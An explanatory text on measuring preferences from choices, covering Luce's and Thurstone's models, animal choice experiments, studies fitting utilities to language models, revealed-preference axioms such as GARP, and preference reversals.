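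Luce's rule and the normal version of Thurstone's model are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the commuter chooses the bicycle over the bus 80% of the time and the bus over a hired scooter 75% of the time. Under Luce's rule the odds multiply, so the commuter should choose the bicycle over the scooter with odds of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92.3% of the time. Thurstone's model gives 93.5%. Even if we knew the first two percentages exactly, we would need nearly 2,000 choices between the bicycle and the scooter for that gap to reach two standard errors. When comparing pairs, a tester can therefore use whichever model is more convenient.

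### What is proportional to what

Luce's rule gives the strength reading of "proportionally responsible" a precise form. Divide the probability of option i by that of option j, and the sum at the bottom cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = vᵢ / vⱼ

The odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their strengths, so if one option is twice as strong as another, the system takes it twice as often. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the options' strengths, including its own, so doubling its strength less than doubles the probability. If the bus has strength 1, the commuter cycles on 50% of mornings when the bicycle has strength 1, 67% when it has strength 2, 80% at strength 4 and 89% at strength 8.

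When a record covers only one pair of options, a researcher can always find strengths that fit it, because the strengths are calculated from the choice frequencies. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* makes the related point that Luce's axiom is vacuous when every choice is between two options. The commuter's record of bicycles and buses therefore can't test the axiom, but a researcher could test it by adding a third option. With pairs alone, a researcher can still check whether the odds multiply as they do in the scooter example. The best check is to measure strength by something other than the choices being explained, such as minutes saved.

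### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's rule fails when some options are near-duplicates. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the standard example. A traveller can go by car or by bus, and both take equally long, so the rule assigns each a probability of 1/2. If some buses are red and others blue, and these are treated as separate options, the rule gives the car and each kind of bus a probability of 1/3. The car's probability has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour of a bus makes no difference to the journey. It would be more sensible for the car to keep its 1/2 and for the two kinds of bus to share the rest.

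The rule goes wrong because it assumes that the noise in each option is independent. On a morning when the traveller doesn't feel like sitting among strangers, both buses become less attractive. Independent noise gives the second bus its own chance of beating the car, as if the traveller's reasons for avoiding the first bus did not apply to it. Thurstone's model produces the same one-third probability if its noise is independent. Nested logit models avoid the problem by grouping similar options and letting them share part of their noise, but the researcher must decide which options to group.

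Duplicate options cause a problem for Luce's rule only when some options are copied more than others. Yellott imagines somebody choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between the same number of identical cups of each. Luce's rule leaves the total probability of choosing coffee unchanged, because the number of copies multiplies the numerator and denominator equally.

The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* include a similar case from the economist Gerard Debreu that is more damaging for measures of strength. Someone choosing between trips to Paris and Rome picks each half the time, but she always picks Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone. Under Luce's rule, the odds of her picking Paris plus a dollar over Rome are its odds against Paris alone multiplied by the odds of Paris against Rome. The first odds are overwhelming and the second are even, so she should pick Paris plus a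 dollar over Rome almost every time. But a dollar hardly helps her decide between two cities, and she still picks each about half the time. Her preference for the extra dollar is weak, but it determines her choice between Paris with and without the dollar because everything else is equal. The frequency of a choice therefore overstates the strength of a preference when the options are very alike.

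### The commuter's weights

The commuter's record has only one bicycle and one bus, so duplicates are no concern. In the logit form, we can write her log-odds of cycling as a weight for each minute saved, minus a weight for rain on wet mornings:

log-odds of cycling = w_time × minutes saved − w_rain × (1 if wet, 0 if dry)

Cycling saves 10 minutes. On dry mornings she cycles 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386, so each minute saved adds 0.139 to the log-odds. On wet mornings she cycles 20% of the time, for log-odds of −1.386, so rain must lower the log-odds by 2.77. Dividing 2.77 by 0.139 gives the value she places on avoiding a soaking, 20 minutes, which an earlier example assumed rather than estimated from her choices.

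These weights predict what she will do on mornings unlike any in the record. If roadworks delay the bus so that the bicycle saves 20 minutes, then on a wet morning the two terms cancel out:

20 × 0.139 − 2.77 ≈ 0

She should cycle on 50% of such mornings. Comparing this prediction with how often she actually cycles will help to show whether her priorities shift with the situation. The prediction is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 33% to 67% if the record covers 100 dry mornings and 100 wet ones.

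Fitting without a constant term assumes that she would be indifferent on a dry morning when cycling saved no time. But she may enjoy cycling for its own sake. A liking worth 1.386 and no interest in saving time would fit her record exactly. The weight of rain would still be 2.77, because it depends only on the difference between wet and dry mornings. However, she would then cycle on only 20% of the wet mornings when the bicycle saves 20 minutes. Two percentages can't determine a constant as well as the weights of time and rain, so a tester who wants to include a constant needs data from mornings with different time savings.

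Comparing weights between people is harder than comparing them within one person. Suppose a colleague with the same journey cycles on 94% of dry mornings and 6% of wet ones, which makes his weights twice as large as hers. He may care twice as much about both time and rain, or he may care as much as she does and choose less erratically. We can't tell which from his choices on these two kinds of morning, however many we record, because the model only determines strength relative to noise. The ratio of the weights doesn't have this problem, and it is the same for both people, who would each trade 20 minutes for a soaking.

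### Animals that divide their effort

Experiments on animals let researchers set the rewards and see how behaviour changes. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let hungry pigeons peck at either of two keys. Each key had its own timer, which made grain available at unpredictable intervals, and the next peck on that key delivered it. Herrnstein changed the timers between conditions but kept the total at about 40 rewards an hour. After switching keys, a bird had to wait 1.5 seconds before a peck could deliver grain, which discouraged it from alternating between them.

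The share of pecks on each key closely followed its share of the rewards:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B is the number of pecks on a key and R is the number of rewards it delivered. When the first key's timer averaged 2.25 minutes and the second's averaged 4.5, the first key supplied two thirds of the grain and received about two thirds of the pecks. This matching law has the same form as Luce's rule, with reward rates in place of strengths. Because reward rates are not inferred preferences, the law avoids the circularity that can arise when strengths are inferred from choices alone.

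Later experiments found regular deviations from it. William Baum proposed a more general version in 1974:

log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Strict matching requires both a and b to be 1. In practice a is often nearer 0.8, so a key with two thirds of the rewards gets about 63.5% of the pecks. The term b measures a bias towards one key that is unrelated to the rewards, such as a bias caused by the key's colour or the side it is on.

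The proportional split also depends on how the rewards are scheduled. With timers, grain may already be available at the neglected key, so pigeons gain by checking it now and then. If each peck instead has a fixed chance of producing grain, they put nearly all of their pecks on the better key. The two-to-one split disappears even though their appetite for grain is the same. The matching law also doesn't specify how pigeons produce the split. They might compare overall rates of reward, or just peck whichever key is more likely to deliver grain at that moment. And because both keys deliver the same grain, matching can't show whether a pigeon prefers grain to something else.

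### Animals that pay

A free choice shows only how an animal ranks the options, and that ranking can depend on what the animal is used to. Marian Dawkins reported in 1977 that hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run as they gained experience of it. To compare how strongly an animal wants different resources, researchers make it work for each one and increase the work required. If its use of a resource falls only slightly as the work increases, economists call its demand for that resource inelastic.

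Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough measured the strength of farmed minks' preferences in 2001. Sixteen animals could push through weighted doors to reach a water pool, a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, other novel objects or an empty compartment. They made the doors heavier and recorded which compartments the mink still visited. The mink valued the pool most on several measures, including the heaviest door they would push to reach it. The empty compartment served as a control, since a mink may go through a door merely to explore.

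The heaviest door a mink will open to reach a resource is a better measure of how strongly it prefers that resource than the number of visits, because weight gives the same scale for every resource. Visits can also mislead if the animal goes less often but stays longer. Door weight is less suited to comparing animals, since a weak mink may give up on a door that a strong one would open. Nor does opening a heavy door to reach a pool show what the mink wants the pool for, which might be swimming, drinking or hunting.

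The researchers also shut the mink out of the pool for a day. Their levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose about as much as when the researchers withheld food. The mental reading of "preference" requires this kind of evidence.

### Fitting utilities to language models

A researcher can put thousands of choices to a language model in an afternoon, which makes it easy to fit preference strengths to large sets of options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used only a sample, concentrating on pairs whose fitted utilities were close.

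They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

The probability depends on the separate variances as well as the gap between the two averages. When the gap is 1, the probability is 84% if both variances are 0.5, but 69% if both are 2.

The fitted utilities predicted the test comparisons more accurately for larger models. The researchers looked for cycles like those of the buyer comparing cars. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages and several wordings of the question.

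Avoiding cycles is good evidence that a model's answers follow a single order. It is weaker evidence that the order reflects what the model values, because any consistent rule for sorting sentences, such as picking the more cheerful one, would also avoid cycles. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, in which models choose between descriptions of outcomes but don't receive what they choose.

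To handle order effects, the researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always answered "A" would score 50% on each pair and look indifferent. That score is a reasonable summary of its choices, but it doesn't distinguish a model with no preference from one whose preference is hidden by a habit of picking the first option.

### Models that had to do the task they chose

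Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) went further in *AI Revealed Preferences* by requiring models to name one of two tasks and then perform it. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. They treat preferences as dispositions to choose, so they take no position on whether the models feel anything.

They estimated the habit of picking by position separately from the preferences. Their Bradley-Terry model adds a term α to the log-odds of choosing the option that comes first:

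log-odds of choosing the first option = β(first) − β(second) + α

This α has the same role as log b in Baum's equation. The researchers report it in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, in which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. The commuter's preference for her bicycle on dry mornings is about 241 points. The position bias of Llama 3.3 70B on one set of tasks was 964 points, so it would choose the first of two equally preferred tasks 257 times as often as the second. The correction keeps this bias out of the estimated preferences, but the choices of a model that nearly always takes the first option provide little information about its preferences. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average.

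In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The others were creative, such as inventing crossword clues or metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. A model that merely avoided long answers would favour the shorter version of every task, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks with the same length of output. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

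This tedium aversion increased with capability, as measured by an index that combines benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be chance in so small a group (p = 0.10). The researchers measured effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and they acknowledge that this may miss much of what makes a task demanding. A tendency to avoid mistakes might also explain the pattern, because the tedious tasks have answers that can be wrong and the creative ones mostly don't.

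Another experiment asked models which of two questions they would rather answer. They strongly favoured "leisure" questions. The researchers made these by taking essays that models had written when free to write about anything, then working backwards to questions that might prompt them. These were the only questions in that set of 200 that a language model had written, so the preference may partly be for their style. The researchers warn more generally that a model may be responding to some feature that happens to go with the label. Language models assigned many of the labels, and agreement between them was only moderate.

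Coherence rose with capability here as well. On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67) and had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted probabilities were further from 50%. In a third experiment, which used work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation between capability and cycles shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out models with a strong position bias. They prefer the unfiltered result, arguing that choices can be incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for describing behaviour, but the filtered result is more informative for measuring preferences between tasks. It leaves open whether capable models have more coherent preferences or are just less prone to choosing an option by its position.

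It is also unclear how much having to do the task changed the models' choices. Wang and colleagues argue that the choices had real consequences for the models, even if the models suspected that they were being tested. But having to do a dull task matters to a model only if it has some preference against doing it, which is what the experiment set out to measure. In the occupational experiment, the researchers also stopped each response after 300 tokens to save money, though they did not tell the models in advance. Asking the same models to choose between the same pairs, with and without doing the work, would show whether the consequences matter. If the choices were similar, hypothetical questions would be a cheaper way to measure the same thing, but researchers would still need to find out whether the preferences carry over to other tasks.

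## Checking choices against the rational choice model

Once a researcher has a record of choices, the researcher checks whether any consistent ranking could have produced them. Economists have developed this check furthest for shopping, because prices and budgets show what else a shopper could have bought.

### Purchases that contradict each other

A shopper spends 10 on apples and pears each day. On Monday apples cost 1 a kilo and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears.

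- Monday: prices (1, 2), purchase (2, 4), cost 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10
- Tuesday: prices (2, 1), purchase (4, 2), cost 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10

At Monday's prices, Tuesday's purchase would have cost only 8. She could have bought it and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer what she bought on Monday. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's purchase would also have cost 8, so by the same reasoning she must strictly prefer what she bought on Tuesday. No utility function can rank each purchase above the other.

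The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, rules out such conflicts. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could afford a different one, she must never buy the other when she could afford the first. Write xᵗ for the bundle she buys at prices pᵗ, and pᵗ·xᵗ for its cost. Then

if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ and xᵗ ≠ xˢ, then pˢ·xˢ < pˢ·xᵗ

Choices can also conflict without breaking this rule. Suppose that later in the week the shopper has 10 a day to spend and buys a kilo of one of three foods.

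| | Rice | Pasta | Lentils | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 10 | 9 | 12 | rice |
| Thursday | 12 | 10 | 9 | pasta |
| Friday | 9 | 12 | 10 | lentils |

No two days' choices contradict each other. For example, she could have afforded the pasta on Wednesday, but she couldn't have afforded the rice on Thursday. But together, her purchases imply that she prefers rice to pasta, pasta to lentils and lentils to rice.

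The generalised axiom, GARP, covers chains of any length. Write xᵗ R xˢ if xˢ cost no more than xᵗ when she bought xᵗ, and xᵗ P xˢ if it cost strictly less. GARP holds if the record contains no sequence of purchases such that

x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ and xᴷ P x¹

Unlike WARP, GARP allows her to buy different bundles on two days when both cost the same, because she may be indifferent between them. Samiran Banerjee and James Murphy proved in 2006 that with only two goods, every violation of GARP includes a direct conflict between two purchases. An experiment therefore needs at least three goods to find a cycle like the one in the table.

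### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a modern statement of his theorem. For any finite record of purchases, the following are equivalent:

- The record satisfies GARP.
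- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each per purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function ranks every purchase at least as high as anything else the shopper could have afforded at the time.

We can think of uᵗ as the utility of a purchase and λᵗ as the value of a little extra money on that day. For the apples and pears, the inequalities are

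u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday)
u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday)

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ(Monday) − 2λ(Tuesday), which is impossible if both λs are positive. For longer records, a computer can use linear programming to look for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities.

If the numbers exist, they also provide a utility function. Suppose the shopper had bought (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. Each costs 10 on the day she buys it and would have cost 11 on the other, so there is no conflict. Setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and her purchases then maximise

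U(apples, pears) = the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears − 10) and (2 × apples + pears − 10)

The theorem guarantees that such a formula exists. It gives no reason to think that the shopper uses it.

The test must assume that more is better. Without that assumption, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any record of choices, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could choose any of them.

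Many real records violate GARP, so researchers measure how severe the violations are. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they treat a purchase as evidence of a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the index is 0.8. It is as if she had overlooked savings of up to 20% of her budget. The cycle of rice, pasta and lentils is milder, with an index of 0.9. The index depends on the worst contradiction, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones.

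### How easily a random shopper passes

Suppose another shopper picks a point at random on each of the two fruit budgets. Her choices conflict only if she could have afforded Monday's purchase on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Monday. If she buys a kilos of apples on Monday, the rest of her money buys 5 − a/2 kilos of pears. On Tuesday the same fruit would cost

2a + (5 − a/2) = 5 + 1.5a

which is within her budget of 10 only if a is at most 3⅓. Since a can be anything from 0 to 10, the probability of this is one third. By symmetry, the probability that she could have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday is also one third. Her choices therefore conflict with a probability of 1/9, and she passes 8 times in 9 without having any preferences about fruit.

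The power of a test is the probability that it detects a failure of the hypothesis. Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that researchers calculate it for GARP by simulating people who choose at random. The power in this example is only 1/9. It would be zero if prices stayed the same and the shopper had more to spend on Tuesday, because she could not have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday. Household spending records often have this weakness when incomes grow quickly and relative prices change little.

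Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, from 1991, combines power with the pass rate:

predictive success = share of people who pass − share of possible behaviour that would pass

If every real shopper passed on the two fruit budgets, the score would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If 80% passed, the score would be about −0.09, and the theory would have done worse than we would expect from its leniency alone.

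Selten's measure suits axioms that a record either satisfies or violates. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains why the measure does not work for formulas with adjustable numbers. The predictions of such a formula usually form a surface with no volume in the space of possible behaviour, so the formula appears to rule out almost everything, even if it comes very close to most possibilities. Similarly, a long enough thread can pass within a centimetre of every point in a room while taking up almost no space.

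Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed measuring the distance instead. They generate made-up behaviour at random, subject to some basic conditions such as that people prefer more money to less. They then fit the model to each made-up pattern f and compare its error with that of a naive rule:

δ(f) = error of the best-fitting version of the model / error of the naive rule

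The model's restrictiveness is the average of δ over all the made-up patterns. A model that can fit nearly anything scores close to 0, and one that rarely does better than the naive rule scores close to 1. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses a later formula that divides the model's average error by the naive rule's, so patterns that the naive rule already fits well have less influence.

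Cumulative prospect theory is a model of risky choice in which people value gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues used a version with three adjustable parameters to predict how people valued 50 lotteries. It predicted the real valuations about as well as any model could, but it also fitted made-up valuations quite well, so its success is weaker evidence than it looks. They also found that two models of play in simple games had the same number of parameters but differed substantially in how much behaviour they ruled out, so counting parameters can't replace testing a model on made-up data.

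A theory becomes more restrictive if its supporters commit to parameter values in advance. Einsiedler took plausible values from earlier studies and used them to predict people's valuations of lotteries without fitting. With these values, prospect theory kept 66% of the improvement over a naive baseline that it achieved when fitted. A rival theory based on aversion to disappointment kept only 3%, so almost all of its apparent success came from fitting. In the commuter's case, a claim made beforehand that a soaking is as bad as losing 20 minutes is much easier to prove wrong than a claim that it is as bad as losing some unspecified number of minutes.

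### A test on 1,182 people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large and powerful test of GARP with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by picking a spot on a line on a screen. The slope of the line set the price of blue points in terms of red ones and changed at random from round to round. At the end, the computer selected one round and one of the two accounts, with a 50% chance for each account, and paid 25 euro cents per point in that account. Dividing the points equally was safe, while putting more into the cheaper account raised both the average payment and the risk.

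Of the participants, 269 (22.8%) never violated GARP, and 534 (45.2%) had an efficiency index above 0.95, which the economist Hal Varian had suggested as a threshold. The average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. These simulated people averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. By Selten's measure, the exact test therefore scores about 0.23, even though most participants failed it. That is twice what the fruit budgets could score if everybody passed.

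These results are strong evidence that people did not choose at random. They are also evidence against exact maximisation of a fixed utility function, since more than three quarters of participants contradicted themselves at least once. At the average score, budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove a participant's contradictions.

Consistency may partly be a skill. Participants under 35 had an average consistency score of 0.920, compared with 0.843 for those aged 65 or over. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, wealth was 15–19% higher when the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory. This correlation doesn't establish that consistency made anyone richer. But if their interpretation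 is right, someone with a low score may have clear preferences but be bad at acting on them.

A person can also score highly while passing up the chance of a larger payment. Somebody who puts every point into the blue account in every round scores a perfect 1, because she behaves as if she cared only about blue points. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing the other account. The researchers tested for this by adding to each person's record a copy with the prices and choices swapped between the accounts. Someone who cares only about money should be as consistent in the combined record as in the original, but the average index fell from 0.881 in the original records to 0.733 in the combined ones.

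People who follow a simple habit can also pass the test. A participant who spends half of her budget on each account whatever the prices will never violate GARP, because someone maximising log(blue) + log(red) would make the same choices. We can't tell from her choices whether she likes that balance of risk and reward or is just following a rule that saves her from having to think.

### Cycles in repeated choices

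The Dutch experiment had only two accounts, so it could not reveal cycles among three or more options in which no two choices directly conflict. The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such cycles in 1969 using five gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Eight students chose between each pair 20 times. They tended to take the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better chance of winning when the gambles were at opposite ends, so their choices formed a cycle.

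Tversky's explanation was that people ignore a small difference in probability and choose by the prize, but choose by probability when the difference is large. A person who follows this rule cares about both the prize and the chance of winning, and these preferences produce her choices even though they don't fit a single ranking.

The evidence for cycles was weaker than it seemed. Tversky had selected the eight students from a group of 18 because they showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight.

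Cycles in percentages can also come from rankings that never contain a cycle. Suppose a person ranks three gambles A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Each choice follows a consistent ranking, but the ranking varies. This explanation has a limit, because any mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy

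P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. If she made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and varying rankings alone could not explain her choices. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied conditions of this kind to new experiments with similar gambles and found that nearly all participants satisfied them.

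### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

There is stronger evidence that preferences depend on how a researcher measures them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets with similar average winnings, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. They also asked people to price each bet separately. Someone who prefers the safer bet should price it higher, but many people chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

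The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit this finding. In experiments published in 1979, they let people play the bets for real money and tested a series of alternative explanations. One of their safer bets offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The matching long shot offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both were worth about $3.85 on average. Real money did not remove the pattern. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher in 69 of 99 cases (70%), compared with 56% in a group without incentives. With real payments, the opposite reversal occurred in only 22 of the 174 cases in which people had chosen the long shot.

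Random mistakes can't easily explain this asymmetry. If each person had one preference and made mistakes equally often when choosing and pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, whatever people preferred. Assuming that people make more mistakes in pricing doesn't help either, because most choices were for the long shot, so extra pricing mistakes would have produced more of the opposite reversal.

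Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra raised a subtler objection in the 1980s. The usual method of getting people to state honest prices adds a lottery of its own, and someone whose preferences violate expected utility theory may have good reason to misstate her price. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a method designed to avoid this problem to try to separate the possible causes. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to preferences that form a cycle, and about two thirds to people overpricing the long shot. People probably overprice it because having to answer in dollars leads them to give more weight to the prize, which is also in dollars.

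### Preferences made during the measurement

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. On this view, a participant works out a price for the long shot from whatever the question makes prominent, so a different question leads her to a different answer.

In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then bid for the products. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth bid an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly everyone bid more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball. A consistency test would not detect the arbitrary number's influence on the bids, because the students still ranked the products sensibly. In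 2012, however, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind in similar experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Plott suggested instead that people may have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, in which case inconsistencies should fade with experience. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found support for this in 1990 by trading with participants who had reversed their preferences. They sold each participant the bet he or she had priced higher, swapped it for the one he or she had chosen, and bought that back at its lower price. After losing money a few times, participants mostly stopped making reversals.

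The trading may have revealed preferences people already had, or people may simply have learned to avoid giving pairs of answers that cost them money. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden suggested in 2003 that market experience can shape preferences as well as uncover them, and found that people's bids moved towards the previous market price. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could randomly assign similar people to markets with different prices. The groups' valuations should converge if the markets help people discover existing preferences, but stay apart if the markets shape those preferences.

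A constructed preference may still cause the choice that follows it. If being asked about price makes a participant focus on the prize, and she then turns down a low offer for the long shot, her new preference may be the reason. But a preference that lasts only while she answers the question is of little use for predicting her choices in other situations.

### What the theorems of expected utility prove

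For choices between gambles, the counterpart of Afriat's theorem is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They assumed that a chooser can rank any two gambles and that her ranking contains no cycles. They also assumed that if she ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middling one. Finally, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions must not change which she prefers. This last condition is called independence. If all of these hold, there is a utility function U such that, for gambles that yield outcome xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ,

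she weakly prefers p to q exactly when Σ pᵢU(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢU(xᵢ)

We can assign a utility of 1 to the commuter's best outcome, a dry ride, and 0 to her worst, a wet ride. We then raise the chance of rain until she is indifferent between cycling and taking the bus. If that happens at 50%, the bus has a utility of 0.5. These utilities are equivalent to the 10, 0 and −10 minutes used earlier, with a different zero and unit.

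This procedure derives her utilities from her preferences between gambles, so it is backwards to say that she prefers the bus at a 60% chance of rain *because* it has the higher expected utility. The theorem proves that her choices can be described as if she maximised expected utility, but it doesn't show whether she calculates anything.

She might, for example, follow a neighbour's rule, "take the bus if the forecast is above 50%". Her choices would then match those of someone who weighs the time saved by cycling against the risk of a soaking. If new bus lanes cut that saving from 10 minutes to 5, the two would choose differently. If a soaking is as bad as losing 20 minutes, a dry ride is now worth 5 minutes and a wet one −15, so someone who weighs them should switch to the bus at a 25% chance of rain. Someone following the neighbour's rule would still switch at 50%. The theorem is compatible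 with both explanations, because saving 5 minutes is a different outcome from saving 10 and can have any utility that fits. To tell them apart, the test also needs a claim about what produces the utilities.

People also violate the conditions of the theorem in ways that seem to reflect what they want. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But given an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people prefer the chance of $5 million. If U is the utility of each prize in millions, taking the certain million implies that

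0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

and the other choice implies the opposite. No utility function satisfies both. An obvious explanation is that people value certainty for its own sake, which is a preference, although not one that expected utility theory can represent if the outcomes are only sums of money.

### Inconsistent choices with preferences behind them

Failing a consistency test therefore does not show that preferences did not influence the choices. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with another set of simulated participants, who followed the Boltzmann rule with log(blue) + log(red) as their utility. When β is low, they make many mistakes and can violate GARP. But by design, only their utility function, the budget and chance affect their choices, and changing the utility function would change those choices. Real people may also violate GARP because something the researcher hasn't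 recorded, such as their mood or what they compare the payment with, changes between rounds.

Donald Davidson argued that consistency is part of what "prefer" means. He thought "preferred to" must be transitive for the same reason "longer than" must be, since otherwise it would be unclear what we were measuring. If he is right, someone whose choices form a stable cycle has no preferences among those options. But a tester who adopts this definition can't count that person as a counterexample to the claim that preferences explain behaviour, because the definition excludes her.

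The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational assumes that people can act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The dealer makes this money only if her preferences determine what she does. The argument also assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost, which is doubtful.

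## Separating preferences from beliefs, abilities and errors

Beliefs, abilities and mistakes also affect choices, so the same record of choices can fit several sets of preferences. The commuter's beliefs about the weather are the simplest example.

### Beliefs about rain

On some mornings it is dry when the commuter leaves home but the sky is grey, and on these mornings she cycles half the time. In the logit model fitted to her record, the 10 minutes she saves by cycling add 1.386 to her log-odds. Cycling half the time means log-odds of zero, so the prospect of rain must take away the same amount:

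probability of rain × dislike of rain = 1.386

She may think that rain has a probability of 0.5 and have a dislike of 2.77, but a probability of 0.25 and a dislike of 5.55 fit equally well.

Her other mornings can't separate her dislike of a soaking from her beliefs about how likely one is. The earlier estimate of 2.77 for her dislike came from wet mornings and assumed she was certain of a soaking on all of them. If she thought there was an even chance that the rain would stop in time, her dislike would have to be 5.55 to explain why she cycles on only 20% of wet mornings. Halving all her probabilities and doubling her dislike leaves every prediction the same. The record does set a minimum of 2.77 for her dislike, because no probability can be above 1.

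To separate the two, a tester can give her a belief. Suppose she reads a forecast that she trusts, and it puts the chance of rain at 0.8. Her log-odds of cycling are then

1.386 − 0.8 × 2.77 = −0.83, or about 30% cycling
1.386 − 0.8 × 5.55 = −3.05, or about 5% cycling

Over 20 such mornings, she should cycle about six times (30%) if the first reading is right and once if the second is. This test works only if she believes the forecast. If her dislike were 5.55 and she halved whatever forecasters say, she would also cycle on 30% of these mornings.

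### Asking for the probability separately

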